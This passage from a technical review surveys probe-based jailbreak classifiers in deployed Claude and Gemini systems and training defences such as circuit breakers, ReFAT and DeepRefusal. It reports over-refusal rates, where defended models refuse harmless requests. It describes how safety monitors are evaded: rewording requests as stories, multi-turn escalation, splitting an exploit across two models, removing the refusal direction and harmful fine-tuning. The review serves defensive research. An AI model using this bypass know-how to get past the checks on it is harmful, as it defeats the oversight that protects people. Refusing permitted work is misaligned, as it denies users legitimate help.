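Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises predictions that disagree with the label, and the weights $u_t$ add up to 1. If the smoothed score is −4 during the harmless opening and 3 once the conversation turns to weapons, each token in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of each later one ($e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$), so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. Scoring the whole exchange as harmless would still be penalised, because if every token scored −4, they would all have equal weight and the loss would be about 4.

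Under the same formula, one stretch of a harmless conversation that wrongly scores 3 dominates the loss, however many other tokens the probe scores correctly. Penalising false alarms this heavily suits a system that checks an answer as it appears, because one high score is enough to block the rest of the answer.

The team tested the probe, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack Anthropic's systems. None of these people's exchanges were in the training data. The threshold allowed 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to be refused. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further. Using all layers gave a success rate of about 1.4%, lower than any smaller selection of layers.

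At this threshold the probe did better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The team notes that the 1.4% may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even late in the answer. The attacks also came from a fixed collection and were not designed to evade the probe.

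### Escalation and the combined score

Even a probe that is slightly worse than a classifier can improve it if the two make different mistakes. On the same exchanges, the larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every average, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

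In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the software combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero, and the classifier scores an exchange at −2. If the probe scores it at 1, the final score is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35 and the answer continues. If the probe scores it at 3, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange pass.

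Anthropic ran this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of one million exchanges, that means:

- 945,000 pass after the probe alone has checked them;
- 55,000 go to the second classifier;
- 500 end in a refusal.

More than 99% of the escalated exchanges are therefore acceptable. A probe that refused everything it now escalates would refuse 110 times as many exchanges as the two-stage system does, which justifies the second stage.

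The 500 refusals include real attacks as well as mistakes, so at most 500 are false alarms, but the exact number can't be worked out from these figures. Neither can the number of attacks among the 945,000. The second classifier can't catch attacks that the probe misses, because it never receives those exchanges. An attacker who keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold has to get past only the probe and the model's own refusals.

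### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid people rewards of up to $35,000 to attack each version of the defence. They had to find one method that would make the model give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that works on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table gives compute relative to the earlier two-classifier defence.

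| Defence | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

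The saving in compute is clearly large, but the gain in robustness over the previous version is much less certain. If the probe system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system before it, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. It seems fairer to conclude that replacing the small classifier with a probe greatly reduced compute use without noticeably weakening the defence.

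Anthropic compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it published for an earlier system, but the rate was already below 0.04% in the two versions just before the probe.

The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the version with probes, but this is only limited evidence that it is robust. They also found none for the two-stage version without probes, and experts outside the bounty programme later did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the version with probes.

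All the paid attackers used the model through its ordinary interface, so they could learn from refusals but couldn't measure the probe's score. The study therefore provides little evidence about attackers with white-box access. It also reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

### Why long inputs defeated Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because they can look much like those of a programmer who wants to secure their own code. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these probes use one layer from the middle of the model and classify the prompt as a whole, without considering the answer.

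Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, such as a question with several software projects attached. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

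Averaging dilutes the evidence. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the other 9,990 are ordinary code and score −1. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 9{,}990 \times (-1)}{10{,}000} = -0.994$$

which is almost the same as for harmless code. The maximum is 5, however much code surrounds the request.

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better, because thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. The team's MultiMax design uses the maximum instead:

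$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \, v_k^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each of the $H$ directions $v_k$ can pick out a different token.

Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time. The harmless long prompts in the team's test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, a length at which a false alarm would be almost certain.

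The team's preferred design takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a window of ten harmful tokens that each score 5 averages 5, while a window with one stray 5 and nine tokens at −1 averages −0.4. The table compares the designs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, in the last row.

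| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest window average (preferred) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

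Anthropic reached much the same rule from a different starting point. Its probe also averages over a short stretch of tokens, and a system that acts as soon as this average crosses a threshold effectively uses the highest average so far.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs they selected from the results again relied on maximums. There was no meaningful difference in performance between the later of the two and the preferred design.

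### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind also tested a cascade, but with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one without further checks. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model, which makes the final decision. If the thresholds were −2 and 4, the system would immediately flag a prompt that scored 5, whereas Anthropic's system would still run its second classifier.

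When the cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, it had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. One version of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges for most settings' errors overlap, so their exact order means little. The 8% comes from a test collection, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.5% that Anthropic measured on live traffic.

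"Error" is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting is sensible for a service where nearly all users are harmless, but a detector can have a low error and still miss many attacks. The preferred probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper says that another of its probes outperformed all the language models, but its results show an error of 2.50% for that probe, which is worse than both Flash and Pro. Still, it is impressive that the probes come close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

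### Attacks that the probes still miss

The preferred probe did much worse when the wording of attacks changed. The team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite harmful requests as stories, and used an automatic check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. The probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests, while Flash missed 20.7%. In conversations that gradually became harmful, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash missed 13.5%.

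Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite other researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible. Their own test was mild, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one attempt at each story and no information about the probe's score. The team had first tried a more elaborate method that revised each prompt after feedback, but dropped it because it did not do significantly better. An attacker with more attempts could probably do better than 42.5%.

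Cunningham and colleagues' figure of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts cannot be compared directly with the 42.5% of attacks missed in Kramár and colleagues' study, because the two studies measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues counted methods that defeated a whole system, including the model's own refusals, on at least six of eight questions. An attack that got detailed answers to only five would not have counted, even though an attacker may need only one. Kramár and colleagues counted single prompts that got past one detector.

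In other ways Anthropic's test was harder. Its attackers were people who could change their approach after each refusal and had a financial reason to keep going. Anthropic's closest figure to Google DeepMind's is 1.4% on a fixed set of exchanges, but that probe also read the model's answers, used every layer and dealt with a different subject. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that use every layer, so nobody can tell from these papers which company's probe is better.

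### Probes in the systems of mid-2026

Google DeepMind says its findings informed the probes now deployed in public versions of Gemini, but the paper doesn't specify which design they use. In July 2026, Anthropic listed real-time probes among the safeguards for Claude Opus 5. It also used linear probes to sample traffic about software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of a model with strong hacking abilities, gives the fullest recent description of a deployed probe. The probe checks all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then checks the escalated traffic, and both results determine whether it is blocked. This is the design of January 2026, except that the first stage, from Anthropic's description, now seems closer to a topic filter. Cunningham and colleagues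 had stressed that their first stage looked for jailbreaks, unlike OpenAI's 2025 filter, which looked for sensitive topics.

Blocks are also less disruptive than before, because most interfaces send a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user still gets a reply. This makes false alarms more tolerable. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless work. It expects fewer false alarms than with the previous version, Claude Fable 5, but more than with Opus 5.

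The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the trigger rate of Fable 5's safeguards at roughly 5%, a hundred times January's 0.05%. The comparison is loose because the 5% is approximate and covers cybersecurity, biology and work on frontier AI models. Still, using probes does not guarantee a refusal rate as low as 0.05%. The rate depends on which subjects a developer wants to block and how many false alarms it will accept.

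Outside testers have had little success against these systems, according to Anthropic, which commissioned the tests. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5, completing one of its test tasks and finding no new universal jailbreak. It spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information for 2 of 200 questions. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The tests covered whole systems, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from the probe.

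Four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended with a working exploit. In each, the testers asked Fable 5.1 only for pieces of work that Anthropic's rules allow, and a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps that turned them into an attack. More accurate probes would not have prevented this, because each request to Fable 5.1 was acceptable on its own and the testers never told the model their overall aim.

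## Training language models to keep their safety representations under attack

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its probes and steering. To prevent this, a developer can train the defence into the weights, so that it comes with every copy. But someone with a copy can still edit or retrain the weights, so a model that withstands adversarial prompts may still fail when its weights are changed.

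Researchers have tried three main strategies. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations a model needs to write harmful text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway. Refusal-feature training removes the refusal direction and trains the model to refuse without it. Most tests used open models from 2023 and 2024 that are now dated and have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

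### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Training uses one set of harmful answers and one set of text whose handling should stay the same. For each example, the software compares the activation $h$ in a frozen copy of the original model with the activation $h'$ in the model under training. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the loss as

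$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, \|h_b - h'_b\|^2 + \beta \, \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_h, h'_h)\big)$$

The subscript $b$ marks harmless (benign) examples and $h$ harmful ones, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The first term keeps harmless activations close to where they were. If one moves from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), the term is 0.2² = 0.04. The second term turns harmful activations away from their original direction. If the original is (3, 1) and the new one is (2, 2), the cosine is about 0.89, so training continues to turn the activation. At (−1, 3), the new activation is at right angles to the original, so the cosine is 0 and the term stops turning it.

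The later layers can't make much use of an activation turned this far, so the model tends to produce incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, and doesn't necessarily refuse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that incoherent text is a poor substitute where users need a clear refusal.

The results depend on the loss and the training data. Training with an alternative loss, which pulled harmful activations towards a fixed random vector, failed to converge. Leaving refusals out of the data used to preserve the model's existing behaviour made it more robust but less capable.

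### RepBend and contrastive learning

RepBend, a 2025 successor, replaces the cosine with the distance between the old and new activations, and adds a term that pulls harmful activations together. Distance has no natural stopping point, as the cosine does at a right angle. According to Simko and colleagues, this means the loss can fall without limit, so developers have to choose carefully when to stop training.

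Their own method uses relative distances, which removes this problem. For a harmful example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(h'_h, \bar{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\bar{h}'$ is the average of the new harmful activations and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 4, and a new activation is 2 away from that average and 5 away from its original. The loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Once the activation is 6 away from its original, the loss is zero and training leaves it alone. A similar term keeps each harmless activation close to its original and away from the harmful average. A further term penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless text.

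Plain harmful requests are of limited use as training examples because a chat model already refuses most of them, so its activations contain little information about dangerous behaviour. Simko and colleagues therefore trained a second version using a small attack network, which is inserted at a random layer and alters the activations until the model starts to give harmful answers. The model then learns from those altered activations.

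The comparison used Llama 3 8B, with the circuit-breaker and RepBend models published by those methods' developers. GCG and REINFORCE-GCG search automatically for text to add to a prompt. The embedding attack needs white-box access because it changes the numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The first three columns of attack success rates use HarmBench's judge, and the fourth uses StrongREJECT, which grades harmfulness more finely. All figures are percentages.

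| Version | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG | Embedding (HarmBench) | Embedding (StrongREJECT) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 31.3 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 2.9 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 2.9 | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Contrastive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| Contrastive, with attack network | 3.8 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

All the methods worked well against attacks that added text. The results for embedding attacks depend heavily on the judge. HarmBench's judge often counts an answer as harmful because of how it begins, even if the rest is nonsense, and circuit breakers tend to produce such answers. The lowest StrongREJECT figure, 4.9%, is two of only 41 requests, and each request was scored by the most harmful of six attempts. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that stronger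 embedding attacks succeeded 100% of the time against circuit-breaker models.

RepBend made the model more robust, but the model lost a third of its accuracy on school mathematics, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. A rival team measured these losses on one published model, so they might be smaller with other settings. Circuit breakers barely lowered scores on the same tests. Xie and colleagues report a large loss for circuit breakers in Llama 3 (42.8% on GSM8K), but they list the same GSM8K and MMLU scores for their circuit-breaker version of Mistral, so the Llama figures are probably a copying error.

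The contrastive method also seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar formats. Simko and colleagues rewrote harmful examples with random capitals and in five other languages, then divided how far training had moved the activations for each rewritten version by how far it had moved them for the original. The worst ratio for each example averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the contrastive method, where 1 means equal movement. But Mistral 7B remained more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the contrastive method, and the team warns that more attempts at attacking the activations could raise the success rates. A model trained this way may also become incoherent when it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

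### Why a conversation can look harmless

Circuit breakers did much worse against conversations that approach a harmful subject over several turns, which need only black-box access. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated such conversations for ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, only slightly less often than against the original model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks. The 54.2% is approximate because the automatic judge sometimes disagreed with the team about what counted as success.

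To find out why, the team studied five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on activations from single requests and answers. It correctly classified more than 99% of the tokens in new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer of each conversation while varying how many earlier turns the model could read.

When the team included more of the conversation, the answer's wording stayed the same but its representation changed, and the probe classified fewer of its tokens as harmful. The biggest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn, although one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. Presenting the whole conversation as a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect seems to come from the content of the earlier turns rather than their role labels.

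This would explain why circuit breakers failed. If the model represents a harmful answer much as it represents harmless text, training has taught it to preserve that activation rather than disrupt it. Five conversations are too few to show how general the explanation is, but the original Llama 3 showed the same trend. Adding multi-turn examples to the training data might partly fix the problem.

### Latent adversarial training

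Ordinary adversarial training for language models searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, then trains it on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) skips the prompts and alters the activations directly. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the general aim as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in T} z_\theta(H + \delta)\Big]$$

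Here $H$ stands for the activations on a harmful request, $\delta$ is a shift added to them, and $T$ is the set of allowed shifts, such as all those up to a certain length. The score $z_\theta$ measures how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ favours refusing over complying. The inner step finds the shift that lowers this score most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to raise the score under that shift. If a model normally scores 3 but the worst shift lowers the score to −1, the outer step tries to raise the −1.

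Two later teams used LAT as a baseline on Llama 3 8B. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 9.1% for GCG and from 29.9% to 20.7% for PAIR. MMLU fell from 65.9% to 63.8%, and over-refusal didn't increase. In Xie and colleagues' tests, LAT cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 2%, but requests presented as programming code still succeeded 49.2% of the time, down from 87.1%. The GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 60.4%.

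LAT gave little protection against removal of the refusal direction. It lowered the attack success rate after removal from 92.5% to 91.0% in Xie and colleagues' tests and from 53.3% to 45.0% in Yu and colleagues'. This evidence suggests that LAT mainly defends against text-based attacks.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked for the reason inside Llama 2 7B. They found that LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected the disturbances to spread it over more. They computed the differences in activation between 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. After LAT, the first two directions accounted for about 54% and 20%, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model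 and 44% and 5% in a version trained with disturbed input embeddings.

The team then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The LAT model refused 16.9%, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained one 38.1%. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so there's no good evidence that LAT made refusal easier to remove. LAT clearly didn't make it harder, while training on disturbed embeddings did. Removing the LAT model's direction reduced refusals the most in all three models, as if LAT had produced a cleaner version of a direction they share.

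### ReFAT

Searching for the worst shift is slow. Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) instead assumes that the worst shift is the loss of the refusal direction.

Yu and colleagues based this assumption on two findings. In successful attacks of four kinds on three models, the average shift in activations pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction. The attacks also largely stopped working when the researchers reset each activation's component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests. They conclude that these attacks share one mechanism, but their refusal direction may combine the harmfulness and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues separated.

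The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1 - p)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

In the first two parts, $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ a refusal. With probability $p$, ReFAT removes the refusal direction $R$ at every layer, and the model has to produce the refusal without it. The third part trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps. It doesn't remove the direction when people use the finished model. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, whereas LAT needs 11 of each.

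The table shows percentages for the original model, ordinary refusal training on the same data, and ReFAT, in that order. The first five rows are attack success rates. The last row is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
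| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 65.9 / 65.0 / 65.2 | 58.9 / 58.2 / 58.2 | 52.0 / 52.4 / 52.4 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.2 / 96.4 / 97.6 | 92.4 / 88.4 / 88.4 | 89.2 / 88.4 / 88.7 |

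The middle figures help separate the effect of removing the direction from the effect of extra safety training. The extra training accounts for most of the improvement against handwritten jailbreaks in Mistral and all of it in Gemma, but little of the improvement against GCG. ReFAT increased over-refusal no more than ordinary refusal training did, and the models lost almost no general knowledge.

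Some GCG prompts still worked, often by getting the model to switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues point out that they calculated the direction from standard English requests. Calculating it from more varied requests might help, but these attacks also suggest that removing one English-based direction doesn't simulate every attack.

### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues developed, removes the direction at random places instead of everywhere at once. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

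$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l \, M_{l,t} \, \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h_{l,t}$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. With the chosen value of 0.5, any one layer and token loses the direction a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The model therefore gets practice at restoring its refusal from many partly damaged states.

Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to a refusal. These examples address a known weakness of safety training, which is that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

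The next table gives attack success rates for the original model, circuit breakers and DeepRefusal. The last two rows cover attacks that remove a refusal direction, either the original model's or one recalculated from the trained model. For Mistral, the first direction comes from a version with extra refusal training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
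| GCG | 24.0 / 0.0 / 2.0 | 34.0 / 24.0 / 6.0 | 82.0 / 0.0 / 8.0 | 46.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Request presented as code | 87.1 / 45.7 / 0.2 | 49.0 / 42.1 / 0.0 | 86.5 / 15.4 / 73.5 | 89.6 / 9.8 / 0.0 |
| Harmful opening supplied | 86.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 30.1 / 5.4 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 17.5 / 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Original direction removed | 92.5 / 48.0 / 0.4 | 90.4 / 7.9 / 0.0 | 94.8 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 78.9 / 27.8 / 1.3 |
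| Recalculated direction removed | 92.5 / 1.2 / 0.2 | 90.4 / 66.0 / 36.9 | not given | 78.9 / 39.5 / 0.0 |

An attacker with white-box access can try both directions and use whichever works better. By that measure, removal succeeds against circuit breakers 48% of the time in Llama 3, 66% in Llama 2 and 39.5% in Gemma. Against DeepRefusal, it succeeds 0.4%, 36.9% and 1.3% of the time, respectively. DeepRefusal has the strongest results of the three strategies against direct interference with refusal, but Llama 2 is a large exception. DeepRefusal also did little to protect Mistral from requests presented as code.

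The random removal explains only part of this. When Xie and colleagues left the examples with harmful openings out of training, GCG's success rate against Llama 3 rose from 2% to 50%, but attacks that removed the recalculated direction still never succeeded. The two kinds of training therefore seem to protect against different attacks.

Over-refusal increases when training removes the direction more often. Llama 3 refused 20.0% of difficult harmless requests when training never removed it, 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% at the highest. In the same tests, the success rate of attacks that removed the recalculated direction fell from 77.7% to 3.3% and then to zero. General knowledge barely changed and the GSM8K score fell by 3 percentage points, but the conversation quality score dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Ordinary refusal training had already lowered that score to 6.27.

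A result from Xie and colleagues casts some doubt on ReFAT. They tried a version of their own method that recalculates the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Attacks that removed the recalculated direction from the finished model succeeded 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on Llama 3. The version wasn't ReFAT itself, and the two teams chose and removed directions differently. Xie and colleagues picked the one direction that controlled refusal best, so their test may have been harder, and ReFAT's 10.4% could be too low because its test was easier.

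### Varied refusals

Neither method explains why refusal becomes so concentrated. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026), Labunets traces this partly to the repeated opening words of refusals in the training data.

If nearly every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests towards the same next word, and so in similar directions. Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank of a matrix $M$:

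$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the perpendicular directions in $M$, ordered from strongest to weakest. If the squared strengths are 9 and 1, the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1, so one direction dominates. If both are 5, the stable rank is 2. For the list of opening words themselves, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals open with the same word and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 opening words.

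In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from 2025, the stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3 for 60 requests. Labunets then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. To make the comparison fair, he stopped training each version once it refused 60% of the questions. Versions trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing their refusal direction reduced refusal less.

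The figures for LAT fit this pattern. If the shares of variation that Abbas and colleagues report are shares of the squared strengths, the stable rank is one divided by the first share. That gives about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original Llama 2 and 2.3 for the embedding-trained version. Their refusal rates after removal rank in the same order, but three models are too few to prove much, especially when two of the rates are close.

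Varied openings are easy to try, but Labunets doubts that they would be enough on their own. He tested removing only one direction. Spreading refusal over a few more dimensions would do less to stop someone who removed several directions, if the model still worked afterwards. The fine-tuning experiment also used one very small model and harmless questions.

### How the training method shapes refusal

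*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of training base models to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates example answers, reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning before each decision to answer or refuse, and ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The percentages are in that order. The first two columns show attack success rates on sets of jailbreak prompts.

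| Model | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47.8 / 45.3 / 21.8 | 34.3 / 6.7 / 1.2 | 59.6 / 42.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 44.2 / 38.6 / 3.4 | 31.0 / 7.9 / 0.0 | 36.0 / 0.8 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3 / 36.6 / 18.8 | 7.4 / 4.3 / 3.8 | 62.4 / 24.0 / 32.0 |

ORPO did better than plain SFT on every measure, including over-refusal. The main alternative, reasoning-augmented SFT, left Gemma with almost no over-refusal but failed to block more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because ORPO needs paired answers and so used a different set of 11,179 examples.

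The methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but built up gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT.

Steering towards refusal changed Gemma's MMLU scores by only a few percentage points, but at the higher of two strengths it cut Llama's to between 0% and 4%. Llama had little measurable knowledge to lose, since it scored only 28.5% to 35.5% before steering and guessing gets 25%. Scores near zero suggest that it had stopped giving usable answers.

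Nguyen and colleagues describe an "alignment trilemma". None of the three methods they tested met all three goals of spreading refusal over many components, keeping it separate from general ability and allowing small, targeted corrections. This is true of the combinations they tried, but three methods and three models can't establish that the goals conflict. They also tested attacks only through text prompts, so ORPO's low attack success rates don't show that its refusals would survive an edit to the weights.

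### Keeping refusal during fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model's weights can permanently remove a direction by editing them. The direction-removal results for ReFAT and DeepRefusal are therefore evidence of how well these defences resist one kind of weight edit. They don't cover further training on harmful examples, which Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude from their study.

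Even a very small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and tracked its refusal cone, the region of directions that each control refusal. As activations for harmful requests moved away from the original cone and the cone itself shifted, attacks succeeded more often. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, which is a problem for companies that adapt a model to their own work.

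RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that edit its activations for the new task. An added loss penalises the part of each edit that falls within the space of the refusal directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(\tilde{h} - h)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation before the edit, $\tilde{h}$ is the activation after it, and $P$ keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If refusal lies along (1, 0) and an edit moves an activation from (2.6, 0.4) to (2.4, 1.9), the change is (−0.2, 1.5). The loss squares only the −0.2, giving a penalty of 0.04, so the module can change the other dimension without increasing this penalty.

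Asif and Amiri report that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned with the penalty learned their new tasks well and kept attack success rates close to those of the original chat models. The penalty helps a developer who wants to preserve refusal, or a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers and controls the loss. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove refusal can train without it.

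## What an attacker gains from knowing the internals

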